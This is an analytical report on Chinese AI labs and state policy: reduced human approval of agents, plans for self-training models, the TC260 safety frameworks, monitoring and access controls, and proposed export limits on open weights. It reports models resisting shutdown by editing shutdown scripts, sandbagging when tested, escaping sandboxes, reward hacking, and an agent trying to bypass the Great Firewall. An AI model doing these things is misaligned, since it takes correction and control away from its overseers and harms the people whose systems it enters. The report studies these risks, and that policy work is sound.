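DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment, but the fee was fixed and DeepSeek had no veto, so it lacked the most direct ways to influence the result. The report also includes findings unfavorable to DeepSeek. Still, a tester that wants more work has a reason not to upset its clients. Báo Mới reports that Concordia has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, and Concordia also helped Z.ai write its risk framework. Its comparison of DeepSeek's model with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 therefore involved two companies it works with.

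The developer's choice of which model to test may matter more. DeepSeek commissioned a review of V4 Pro 0813, which it had begun phasing out in September, while V4.1 Flash-1017 became the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release. Fangcun could test the newer model within days because it did not need DeepSeek's permission or money.

Fangcun has a commercial interest in its findings, because it develops safety products and a striking result about a famous model is good publicity. American government testers may also face political pressure when they assess Chinese competitors. CAISI reduces this concern by describing its benchmarks and settings in detail, and anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks.

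## How much human oversight do the developers expect to remain?

Leading figures at Chinese AI companies expect people to approve fewer of AI agents' individual steps, and several expect AI to do more of the work of building its successors. Most of them welcome both changes. Hardly any predict in public that people will lose the ability to correct or stop AI, though DeepSeek's policy lists this among the risks the company tests for.

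None of these outcomes guarantees the others. A company could let an agent write code all night without approval while its own staff still do all the research on the next model. It could also automate most of that research and still be able to switch the whole system off.

| Prediction | Who expects it | Date or condition | Do they welcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve fewer of an agent's steps | Z.ai; Yao Shunyu of Tencent; DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, in a personal post | Z.ai: the next GLM model; Liu: the near future; Yao: no known date | Z.ai and Yao do; Liu is resigned to it |
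| AI does most of the research that produces its successors | Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu; Z.ai is building towards it | Wu: once AI can learn from the physical world; Z.ai: first steps with the next GLM model | Yes |
| People lose the ability to correct or stop AI | DeepSeek's policy treats it as a risk, without forecasting it | None | No |

### Fewer approvals for each task

Companies have a practical reason to stop asking people to approve every step an agent takes. If an agent needs 300 steps to repair a large program and a person spends 20 seconds checking each one, the checks take 100 minutes, and the person will probably pay less attention to the last 50 steps than to the first 50.

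Z.ai wants its next model to do much of this checking itself. In a September 2026 stock exchange filing, the company said it would train the model to split long tasks into parts, use tools, recover from errors and verify the final result, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. If the training works, a person would mainly set the goal and judge the outcome.

DeepSeek is moving in the same direction. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that in August the company developed a "harness", the software that connects a model to other programs, to let its models run code and work through long tasks with more autonomy.

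Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, expects this to change his job. He writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations efficiently on graphics chips. In a blog post of 13 September, translated in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he predicts that he will soon have to work as a "mecha pilot" for agents, a reference to the people who steer giant robots in Japanese cartoons. A pilot chooses the direction and can intervene, but does not approve each of the robot's movements. Liu was not writing on DeepSeek's behalf.

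At a symposium in Hong Kong in November, Yao announced plans for Tencent laboratories in which AI systems run complex experiments from start to finish, according to Inc. Russia. His example was inverse protein folding, finding a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a chosen shape. He thought the technical problems would eventually be solved but that social and organisational barriers would be harder to overcome.

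### AI that helps build its successor

Z.ai has published the most concrete plan. It calls the approach "fully self-training" and defines it as training the next GLM model in environments that the previous one built. The plan has three parts:

- Data: models produce training examples, partly by playing against each other. Rules, test runs, other models and human spot checks then filter the examples.
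- Environments: agents turn real-world tasks into training exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers.
- Infrastructure: the model helps to improve the software that trains and runs it.

"Fully" overstates this, since people still make spot checks and the model only assists with the infrastructure. But spot checks are weak oversight when mistakes are rare. If one training example in 10,000 teaches the model to cheat, staff who read 1,000 random examples have about a 90% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. The models that review the data could catch more, unless they tend to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

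The environments are a bigger worry, because an agent that writes both an exercise and the program that marks it can leave a loophole. The next model may then learn to use the loophole instead of doing the task. Chinese developers already report this kind of reward hacking in environments that people helped to design.

Z.ai raised $5 billion in September and set aside about 60% of the net proceeds for its next models and the self-training system, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). That share, roughly $3 billion, also covers ordinary training and computing equipment. The company expects to spend all the proceeds by the end of June 2028, but that date is a budget deadline, not a forecast of when the self-training system will work.

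Liu's post suggests that the infrastructure part could advance quickly. He expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year, or between March and September 2027. His forecast is more credible than most because he is a specialist describing his own work, but kernels are unusually easy to automate because a computer can measure whether a new one is correct and faster.

Yao seems to find recursive self-improvement unremarkable. In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a very plain idea". He may mean that developers already use models to write code and prepare data, so using them for more of the work is the obvious next step. The idea could still be hard to carry out. In January, Yao had said that Chinese researchers prefer problems that someone has already shown to be solvable, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star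 Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). One of his examples of a neglected problem was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its main training. He said nobody knew how to do it or whether it was possible.

MiniMax says self-improvement has already begun. In February 2026, it claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code, according to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. People may still have chosen the experiments, reviewed the code and decided what the results meant, so this does not mean that AI was doing 80% of the research. In "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", the researchers behind the MiniMax 2.7 model later wrote that the model could update its memory and build up complex skills while running reinforcement-learning experiments, and that this experience fed back into its learning.

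Moonshot is not known to have published a comparable account. It is investing heavily in coding agents, as Qian notes, and these could automate much of the same work.

Alibaba's Wu has the most ambitious goal. In a speech in September 2025, he set out a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then to superintelligence, which would far surpass people. AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself. According to Qian, Wu argues that existing data are not enough for the last stage because they contain only what people have already expressed. AI would need to learn from the physical world, and could then build its own training infrastructure and upgrade its own architecture.

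Wu's condition suggests a slow process, since a robot needs real time to pick up a box and learn from dropping it. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, has described a similar loop in which a model acts in the world through "hands and feet" and learns from the results. Qian thinks these ideas partly reflect a shortage of computing power, because companies with too few chips have a reason to favour a theory in which chips matter less.

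In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. In the first stage, AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. It then begins to choose how to improve itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers gave no timetable, but they expected software engineering to reach that stage more easily than robotics or scientific discovery.

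On this scale, Z.ai and MiniMax are probably still at an early stage, because their engineers designed the overall procedure. Results so far are also modest. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter language model and used the results to plan its next attempts. The model had improved slightly after four rounds.

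Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to a loop with no people in it, but a weaker one to Z.ai's plan, which would greatly reduce the human work in each round even if people still buy the chips and run the final tests.

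### Losing the ability to correct or stop AI

The developers' best-known warnings are about other dangers. Yao's warning in Hong Kong that models would soon reach a threshold of real harm was about people misusing them, first in cyberattacks and then in biology. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may be entirely under that person's control. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, Yao thought biological risks would be harder to manage because civilian uses are often difficult to separate from harmful ones.

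At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said that AI could begin to take people's jobs within five to ten years and could take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He called on companies to act as "whistle-blowers" by telling the public which jobs AI was likely to automate first, according to Fortune's *Is China about to win the AI race* (2025). Chen was positive about the technology itself but clearly did not welcome this loss of work. Even if his forecast came true and people had little work left to do, they could still have the power to switch AI systems off.

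DeepSeek's systemic-risk policy comes closest to addressing loss of control directly, but it does not estimate how likely this is or when it might happen.

Automated research could make loss of control more likely without anyone intending it. If a model designs its successor's training data, tasks and grading, the developer's staff may no longer understand why the successor behaves as it does. They could still go back to an earlier version, but only if they noticed the problem. The road map recognises part of this risk. It says developers would need human supervision to make sure each round brought a real improvement, and a reliable way to tell whether a model had become more capable or just better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests.

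Competition could also stop companies from using the control they have, because none may be willing to halt its own system first. Liu writes that if he slowed down or sabotaged his own model's training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He therefore sees "no choice" but to join an arms race.

### What would replace approval of each step

Developers and safety researchers mostly propose four substitutes: tests before release, limits on what an agent can access, monitoring while it works, and outside audits. All of them work better when the developer runs the model.

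| Substitute | When the developer hosts the model | When someone else runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer can retest the model and replace it if a problem appears | The results describe the original weights, which the user may change |
| Access limits | The developer can restrict the tools and websites available through its service | The operator sets the limits, or leaves them out |
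| Monitoring | The developer can compare activity across many accounts | Only the operator can see what the copy is doing |
| Outside audits | Auditors can examine the service and its logs if the developer agrees | Anyone can test the weights, but nobody can inspect every operator |

Access limits are probably the most useful of these for a careful operator, because they work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Hosted products need them too. When Lingua Sinica tested a version of the agent program OpenClaw that Tencent had built into WeChat, the agent tried to get past the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, to look for information. Tencent has since promised tighter controls on its agents' internet access. Someone who downloads Hy4 can impose much the same limits by running it on a machine with no internet connection.

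Monitoring also works on a private copy if the operator sets it up. A bank could have a second model read everything its agent does and pause the agent when something looks wrong. But a small firm may not know it should do this, and a criminal won't want to. A developer could publish a monitor and cautious default settings with the weights. This would protect careless users fairly well, but a hostile user could delete both.

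In Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model interfered with its own shutdown much less often when guardrails were on.

Developers can test a model before release regardless of what users do with it later. The road map calls for verified testing environments in which developers can check that each update is safe and beneficial before they deploy it. With open weights, however, the original developer does not control all the updates. Anyone with enough hardware could download a model that is good at building training exercises and use it to train a successor, without the original developer's spot checks or release tests. For now this would take a well-equipped company or government, since the largest open models are hard even to run.

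Dong Yinpeng of Fangcun AI told Global Times that if AI increasingly helps develop the next generation of AI, supervision may have to cover the development process as well as the finished model. This matters especially for a company that publishes weights, because training is the last time it can correct every copy at once. Auditors could, for example, examine how Z.ai's models generate and mark their exercises, and test whether the human spot checks catch deliberately planted errors. Fangcun sees this as an area for future products, so it stands to gain from the conclusion, but the reasoning seems right.

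A writer for Lingua Sinica visited several Chinese labs in May 2026 and found the people who train agents working on how to constrain them well before regulators published guidance. One team had built an internal safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American research group that tests what AI agents can do. Commercial pressure to release agents quickly was strong, and the writer saw a "deal-with-it-later pragmatism" at every lab they visited.

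Yao favours a mixture of open and closed models as the best way to strengthen defences, according to Inc. Russia, and says any company that releases models openly must take safety seriously. Tencent reports that Hy4's biological abilities are well below the company's own high-risk threshold. If a later model crossed that threshold, Tencent could keep the weights private and supervise the model on its own servers, but it has not promised to do so.

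### Do the companies take superintelligence seriously?

Thibodeau's impression in November 2026 was that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far beyond human level. He suspects that this shapes how they think about risk, and he adds that opinion could change quickly.

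Much of the evidence supports the claim about human-level AI. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in AGI and plans to at least double the size of every department. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports that Yao wants to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. In statements reproduced by Personal Learnings, an online library of newsletter articles, Zhang Peng says Z.ai was founded to find out what AGI is, and Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after his ambition to reach it. Founders have good commercial reasons to say such things, but Z.ai has also committed a large part of its new money to the goal.

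Lingua Sinica disagrees and concludes from the visits in May that AGI is not the labs' concern. But the author met only a few people at each company, and most of them had practical problems to solve. Engineers working to stop agents from hacking websites may not talk much about AGI even if their chief executive does. The Wire China argues that outsiders have wrongly taken Beijing's interest in economic uses of AI as a sign that Chinese labs do not care about the frontier.

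Qian gives another reason not to rely on what companies say. She thinks MiniMax and the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute were both attempting recursive self-improvement (RSI) without using the term. The institute claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Some developers have since begun using the term. Z.ai used it in English in its September filing, and MiniMax listed "RSI" among the tasks on which it rated M4 in December.

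The evidence on superintelligence is more divided. In Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), some engineers at top Chinese labs said an existential threat seemed distant because the technology was still immature and their own models trailed the American ones by months or more. Qian told Mint that people at American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. Yao has talked a good deal about uses of AI. In June he said that AI's methods had matured and that it was now harder to find the right problems to solve with them, according to Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). People who expect superintelligence soon would probably emphasise something else.

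Wu's speech is the clearest evidence against Thibodeau, since the head of one of China's largest technology companies named superintelligence as the goal. But Alibaba sells cloud computing and would benefit from a future that needs vast amounts of it. Liu, who has no such product to sell, writes about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. He fears a society in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves and everyone else is left with weak ones, so he wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap.

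The terms AGI and superintelligence also overlap. Semafor defines AGI as AI that exceeds human capabilities, which others would call superintelligence. A company that says it is pursuing AGI may therefore be aiming higher than Thibodeau's distinction suggests.

His reading is therefore more convincing about risk than about ambition. Wu presents superintelligence as something to build, and Liu worries mainly about who will own it. Neither dwells on whether people could control it. In November, the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* described the danger of losing control in starker terms than these companies usually do. Spot checks, monitoring and release tests, the substitutes for direct supervision, all assume that people, or tools they trust, can recognise bad work. That assumption is reasonable for a model about as capable as its supervisors, but much riskier for the self-improving system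 Wu describes.

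## What does the Chinese state say about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials have warned since 2024 that AI might escape human control, and their warnings have become more specific each year. By September 2026, an official framework was describing models that had refused to shut down. But most of this language appears in documents that companies have no direct legal duty to follow. The binding rules mainly concern what AI services tell the public, how institutions review research, and how companies report security incidents.

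### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to promote consensus among governments, companies, researchers and individuals, according to the English text from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards (*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). The Straits Times reports that the framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and might then compete with people for control. This claim is cautious and gives no likelihood or timing.

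The second version, released on 15 September 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. A leap would make the scenario harder to manage because regulators might not have time to tighten the rules step by step, as they could if models improved gradually. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to a later expert commentary on the website of the CAC, the internet regulator, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

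Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second version of the TC260 committee's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. It wrote the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the official text, confirms press reports that it covers evading safeguards and resisting shutdown. It says that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security protections. The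 model may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A separate box gives examples:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could keep working.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

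TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports without naming any company. The third closely resembles the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The first also fits what Concordia AI and Fangcun AI reported about DeepSeek's models later that autumn, so the problem affects Chinese systems as well as American ones.

The earlier versions described what AI might do one day, while the third also describes things that models have already done. It lists these among the defects of current models, alongside "hallucination", in which a model makes up facts. It puts the larger danger of AI escaping human control in another category, with AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics. This distinction seems sensible, because a model that rewrites a shutdown script in a test has a defect that engineers can study but is far from competing with humanity for power.

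The preface also says AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement at an accelerating rate, and that people should be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Z.ai and MiniMax describe much the same process as a goal or an achievement.

The framework criticizes both closed and open models. It says outsiders struggle to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, whose makers set the rules alone. It also says users of open models can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms, and no one can repair every copy at once.

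All three versions of TC260's framework leave the most extreme risks largely to future work. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework recognises two routes to catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and calls for consensus-based guidelines on such risks. In the third version, TC260 still only proposes to "actively study" such guidelines. The paper counts an event as catastrophic if it causes at least billions of dollars in damage, a threshold it says is consistent with the most severe tier in China's disaster relief plan.

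### What Xi Jinping and the Party press have said

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". He also said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American non-profit that advocates international limits on AI. MIRI compiled the statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection probably makes Beijing look more worried than a full set of speeches would.

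The regulators did take up Xi's words, though. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse. Two months later, the third framework used almost the same list in its principle on preventing loss of control. That principle ends by stating that AI must always stay under human control. The preface also describes the framework as an attempt to answer four "questions of the times", most likely the four that open Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a state media article on Xi's speech. The first is how people should coexist with machines that begin to think.

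When China's leader, Xi Jinping, has spoken about losing control of AI, other officials have a reason to repeat what he said and show that they are acting on it, whereas a standards committee can write about the same risk without committing anyone else. But Xi spoke in general terms and did not say which models or abilities would be unacceptable.

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside them, according to CNA.

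The Party's own publications have carried stronger warnings. On 30 September, Zeng Yi, director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote about superintelligence in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper for officials. Colville reports that Zeng warned of an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl and argued that no one should develop or deploy superintelligence until they can guarantee that they can control it. He also wanted people to stay involved in any recursive self-improvement and advised against putting AI into every part of human life.

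Zeng works under Beijing's city government and sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI, but he was giving advice rather than announcing policy. Colville thinks that many of Zeng's ideas would be new to Party officials, and that the Party hierarchy is "perhaps" taking catastrophic risks more seriously.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article on human survival and the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. Observers disagree about how authoritative the article is, because *Qiushi* prints Xi's own speeches, which officials treat as instructions, but also essays by lower officials and scholars. Its editors are very unlikely to publish an argument that the leadership rejects, so the article shows at least that officials are now allowed to discuss this danger openly, though not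 that the leadership has decided what to do about it.

The article's subject also had some precedent. The commentary on the CAC's website had already linked loss of control to human survival, and the third framework calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development".

### What officials mean by "controllable"

Chinese officials often say that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the phrase on 15 September, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). In China the phrase covers much more than the promise about autonomous AI that a Western safety researcher may hear in it.

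The third framework repeatedly warns about models that produce illegal information, a category that in China includes many kinds of political speech. It says false or biased training data can weaken a model's alignment with the right values. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, lists other risks in the document that American policy texts tend to leave out. They include threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", loss of cultural diversity, and "information cocoons", in which personalised content cuts people off from other views.

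National security is also part of controllability. The framework counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which China does not control, could endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

As a result, a company can satisfy one part of the standard while failing another. A model might refuse every forbidden political question as a chatbot but still rewrite its shutdown script when given tools and a long task. A regulator who tested only the chatbot's answers would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves as an agent.

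Some tools serve both safety and political control. If the authorities can identify an agent and cut off its access, they can stop it whether it is attacking a hospital's computers or spreading banned political material. Beijing therefore has a reason to build these controls even if it thinks runaway AI is unlikely, so their existence is only weak evidence of how much it fears a catastrophe.

### What developers have to do

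Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He also thought that following it would help a company win users' trust. Developers need the CAC's permission to offer their models to the Chinese public, so the framework has more influence than its legal status suggests.

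Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260 and the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

The third framework asks companies to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, told state media that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

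Some of those checks do not yet exist. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, which worked on the framework, said in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

The framework also grades risk by how capable an AI system is, where people use it and how widely. These criteria suit a hospital that installs a diagnostic tool, but they are harder to apply to a company that publishes weights, since it cannot know where others will use the model or how many copies they will run. DeepSeek's tiers avoid this problem by comparing the model with other models, but they do not account for where people will use it.

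#### Rules on agents

In May 2026, the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. It also says users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them.

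Humans can have the final say without approving every step. According to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, an appendix to the third framework asks for human approval only of high-risk operations. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. Operators who retire an agent should cancel its credentials and shut down any processes it left running. The commentary compares this with how a company hires, supervises and dismisses an employee.

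This is compatible with what Z.ai and Tencent want, because an agent could work through hundreds of routine steps alone and stop only before it deletes a database or transfers money. Deciding in advance which steps are dangerous is difficult, because an agent can do serious damage through a series of small actions that each look harmless.

News reports say the May policy "requires" these measures, but they also call it a set of guidelines, and it is probably not enforceable on its own. That would help explain why China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to CNA. China has already issued a standard for agent identities, GB/Z 185-2026, but the "Z" marks it as guidance.

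#### Ethics review and incident reports

China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require institutions to set up an ethics committee if their AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must review the committee's decision on certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger people's safety or health. DeepSeek's AI Technology Ethics Committee may partly reflect these measures, although its role in releasing weights comes from the company's own policy.

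An ethics review happens before or during research, so in principle it could catch a dangerous plan early. But the institution doing the research appoints its own review committee, and a general-purpose model does not fit easily into a system that reviews one project at a time. It is also a matter of judgement whether a coding agent that can rewrite its shutdown script counts as a highly autonomous system that endangers people.

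The 2025 duty to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities applies only after something has gone wrong. It would presumably apply if a Chinese AI agent broke into another company's servers, but probably not if a model disabled its shutdown script in a closed test, because nobody outside would have been attacked. Regulators could therefore miss the early signs of loss of control that their own framework describes.

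China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the Chinese public, and much of their content concerns lawful output, training data and users' rights.

| Measure | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Lawful content and data; security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion | Yes |
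| Ethics review measures (2023) | Ethics committees for sensitive research; outside review of some projects | Yes |
| Incident-reporting measures (2025) | Reports to the authorities on serious cybersecurity incidents | Yes |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour; final say for users | Probably not by itself |
| Safety framework, third version (September 2026) | Safety at every stage; AI always under human control | No, but regulators can use it as a yardstick |
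| National standard for agent safety | Still being drafted in September 2026 | Yes, once it takes effect |

No binding measure in force is known to require a developer to test a model for deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown before publishing its weights. A broader law could change this. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into wider AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. The agent standard will probably arrive sooner, since research into a law can take years.

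### Talks with the United States

The Chinese and US governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 and had not held another by late 2025. The newsletter AI Safety in China suggested that Xi's remarks to Donald Trump around that time might show interest in continuing the dialogue.

Before the two leaders' planned meeting in September 2026, Guo called on all countries to stop AI from "getting out of control". He wanted the United Nations to play the main role and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions. He was partly making a point about safety, since a runaway agent could cross borders in seconds. He was also claiming a role for China in writing the rules, at a time when Beijing was accusing American companies of using safety to protect their lead.

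In November, statements from Trump and Xi addressed guardrails for AI, meaning agreed diplomatic limits. American and Chinese accounts of such an agreement need to be compared carefully, because the two sides define the danger differently. OhmyNews points out that proposals before the US Congress, such as audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence, focus on how powerful a model is. China's framework covers those dangers too, along with threats to political and social order, and it counts American export controls as a risk.

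This could complicate a negotiation. Chinese officials could describe an easing of chip controls as a step towards AI safety, while American officials would see it as a large concession that had little to do with safety. The two sides would agree more easily on incidents. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and broke into a company's systems in the other, both governments would call it a loss of control, and each would want to hear about it quickly.

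### How worried is Beijing?

One reading is that the Chinese state now takes catastrophic risk seriously. In two years, official documents have gone from describing loss of control as a distant scenario to listing observed behaviour. Xi has spoken about human control, and Party publications have discussed superintelligence and human survival. These changes began before the American warnings of September 2026, so Beijing was not simply responding to them.

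CNA reports the other reading, that Beijing sees AI as a powerful technology the state can govern with standards, testing and supervision. The third framework calls promoting innovation its "first priority". It also favours regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which companies can make mistakes and correct them. OhmyNews says these companies can be exempt from liability under certain conditions. Since early 2026, Beijing has been pushing to bring AI into every industry, which is hard to reconcile with Zeng's advice to keep it out of some parts of life.

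A report from a major state-affiliated think tank also supports the second reading. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The report appeared around the end of 2025, however, and the think tank may have changed its view since the break-ins of 2026.

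The two readings are compatible, because a government can believe both that AI might cause a catastrophe and that competent officials can prevent one, as it does with nuclear power. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks, and that the difference lies in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

Beijing's willingness to make sacrifices for safety is a better guide to its priorities than its documents are. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, which shows that the state can hold back a product. But those rules dealt largely with content and data, and Beijing is not known to have delayed a model because it might escape human control. In September 2026, the third framework called for vigilance about AI that improves itself. That same month, Z.ai told investors that it would spend part of $5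 billion on building such a system, and no regulator is known to have objected.

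## Will the Chinese state restrict open weights?

As of early December 2026, no Chinese rule in force forbids companies from publishing the weights of strong models. On 16 October, however, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Under the draft, publishing the weights of the largest models would count as an export. The Ministry of Commerce says it would license such releases automatically, so the proposal would give Beijing the power to stop them, but Beijing does not yet plan to use it.

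### Signals in both directions

| Date (2026) | Body | What it did | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to early July | Ministry of Commerce, with planning commission officials | Discussed limits on overseas access with AI companies | Restriction |
| 16 July | China and other founding members | Signed the agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization | Openness |
| 17 July | Xi Jinping | Called for open source and for measures against loss of control | Both |
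| During the year | Planning commission (NDRC) | Tied open-source sharing to compliance systems | Mild restriction |
| During the year | National standards body | Began drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models | Depends on the final text |
| 16 October | Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology | Proposed export controls, with easier terms for open source | Both |
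| Early November | Planning commission | Said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethics guidelines | Mild restriction |

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai carries the most authority. He said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Homeland Security News Wire reads this as unconditional support, but Webster disagrees. In the second of his four points, Xi called for awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general. Because it predates today's language models, it is weak evidence of a decision about their weights.

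The foreign-policy case for openness is stronger. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, sees open weights as a geopolitical position for China. Roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. If Beijing stopped new releases, it would gradually lose this position as the models already in use became outdated.

The new Cooperation Organization could spread Chinese models further. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Homeland Security News Wire points out that such an institution could also ration what it distributes. The Ministry of Commerce has already promised members easier technology exports for training, sharing and joint rule-making. If China later tightened its controls, members might still get models that other countries could not.

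Reuters reported the first sign of restriction on 7 July. According to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型*, which relays the report, three people with knowledge of the talks said the Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The meetings covered limits on closed models and on some open-weight ones, perhaps only future releases. Officials also considered treating the leak or theft of core AI technology as a crime under national security law. They worried that the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos, a model good at finding software flaws, against China.

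The October draft confirms that the talks were serious, although it is less strict on open weights than the July report suggested. The planning commission's link to compliance and the draft standards may matter more in practice. For example, a standard could specify which tests developers should run before a release, and regulators could ask about those tests when a company applies for a permit.

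### What the export proposal covers

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The version in force dates from July 2025, when the government added several battery manufacturing technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation, describes that addition as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in these technologies. The catalogue already included two AI entries, which officials added in 2020 during the first American attempt to force a sale of TikTok.

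Of the 23 proposed AI entries, 6 are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. Companies could not export:

- AI technology for cyberattacks, or for generating malicious code and varying it to avoid detection, where it meets the draft's conditions on sensitive targets.
- Large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data.
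- High-performance agents designed specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work.

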